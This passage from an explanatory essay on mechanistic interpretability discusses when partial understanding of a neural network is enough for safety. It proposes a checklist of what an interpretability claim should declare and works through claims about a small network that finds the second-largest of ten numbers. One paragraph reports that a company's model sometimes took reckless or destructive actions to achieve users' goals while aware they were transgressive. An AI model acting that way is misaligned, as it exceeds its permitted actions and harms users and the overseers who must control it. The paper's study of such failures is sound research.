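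So partial understanding can be enough even for this use, if we have a limit on the effects of the part we don't understand. Finding such limits is difficult for the same reason that compact proofs don't yet scale. Somani accepts that nobody will prove that a large language model never produces harmful output on any input, and suggests aiming for exact claims about limited ranges of inputs. Software engineers can similarly prove that one routine handles memory safely, even though they can't prove that a whole web browser will never crash.

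Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour in the long term, although the approach's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They add that partial understanding with good safeguards may be acceptable for ordinary AI services. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece doesn't show.

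In 2026, AI companies described more modest uses. In June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out. This claim concerns what the researchers found in the model during behaviour they had already seen, so it doesn't depend on what the rest of the network might do. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests and worked on the model's training. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) explains in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once people use a model, and describes a way to find them from users' responses. Companies that look for unknown failures after release are not relying on an account that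 rules them out beforehand.

### What a claim of understanding should declare

A reader can't judge whether an account is good enough without knowing what it covers. Barez and colleagues already ask researchers to state how much of a network they examined and to write "we found no deception circuit among these components" instead of "no deception circuit exists". The longer list below is a new synthesis of the cases in earlier sections, not an established standard. A claim to understand a network's mechanism should declare:

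1. The phenomenon and the contrast. An account of why GPT-2 outputs "Mary" rather than "John" may not explain why it outputs a name at all.
2. The range of inputs, including how often different kinds occur.
3. The starting state and the stopping condition. In a network with a loop, either one can change which parts are relevant.
4. The parts it treats as basic, such as units, features or attention heads.
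5. The error left over, both for a single step and for a whole run. An account that is right about 99% of steps may be little better than a guess after a hundred.
6. The rival accounts that the evidence excludes, and any that it doesn't.
7. The intended use, since this determines how strict the rest of the list has to be.

Some entries will be short. For a network without a loop, the starting state and stopping condition are usually obvious. Researchers may have to write "unknown" for the error over a whole run, but that is still more useful to a reader than omitting the entry.

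### Which claims about the 432-parameter network pass

Several entries are easy to fill in for ARC's network, which is meant to find the second-largest of ten numbers. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, the basic parts are the 16 hidden units, the hidden state starts at zero, and the run stops after the tenth number. The other entries depend on the claim being made about the network.

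| Claim | Good enough for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Units 2 and 4 together hold the largest number so far | Explaining how the network tracks the maximum, and planning an intervention on it | The error from treating the weights as exactly 0, 1 or −1 |
| The angle of the hidden state encodes the position of the answer | Describing lists in which all but the two largest numbers are zero | The effect of the other eight numbers |
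| The network is right on 95.3% of lists | Predicting its average accuracy on similar lists | Any account of the mechanism |
| The network finds the answer by computing all ten leave-one-out maxima | None of the three uses | A match with the trained units, and evidence against other methods |
| No particular kind of list makes the network fail every time | None of the three uses | A limit on what the 11 undescribed units can do |

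The claim about units 2 and 4 passes with a qualification. It follows from the weights by induction, so it covers any number of steps, and the version with an old and a new maximum only restates it. But the error from rounding the weights can grow as the loop repeats. Suppose the weight that carries the maximum forward were 0.99 instead of 1. If the largest number came first, the network would multiply it by 0.99 nine times before the end of the list, leaving $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$ of it. A later number only slightly smaller than the maximum could then replace it. The rounding error hardly matters for explaining what the two units do, but it matters a great deal for predicting how often the network makes mistakes.

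Keane's finding about the angle describes part of the mechanism, but only for the simplified lists. The 95.3% accuracy figure covers ordinary lists and has a known sampling error, but it doesn't show how the network works, because a network with a completely different mechanism could have the same accuracy.

Even the incomplete account suggests where to look for a hidden weakness. The method of leave-one-out maxima needs at least two positive numbers, because the network's running maximum can't go below zero. Each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability that a list of ten has fewer than two positive numbers is

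$$\frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%.$$

This probably explains why ARC's hand-built network is right only 99% of the time. The trained network might fail on such lists too, or its other units might handle them. Its average accuracy doesn't show which, since these lists would make up less than a quarter of its errors even if it got every one wrong. Anyone can find out by generating such lists and running the network on them. We wouldn't know which lists to generate to test for a weakness that no account suggests, so we would need a limit on what the 11 undescribed units can do.
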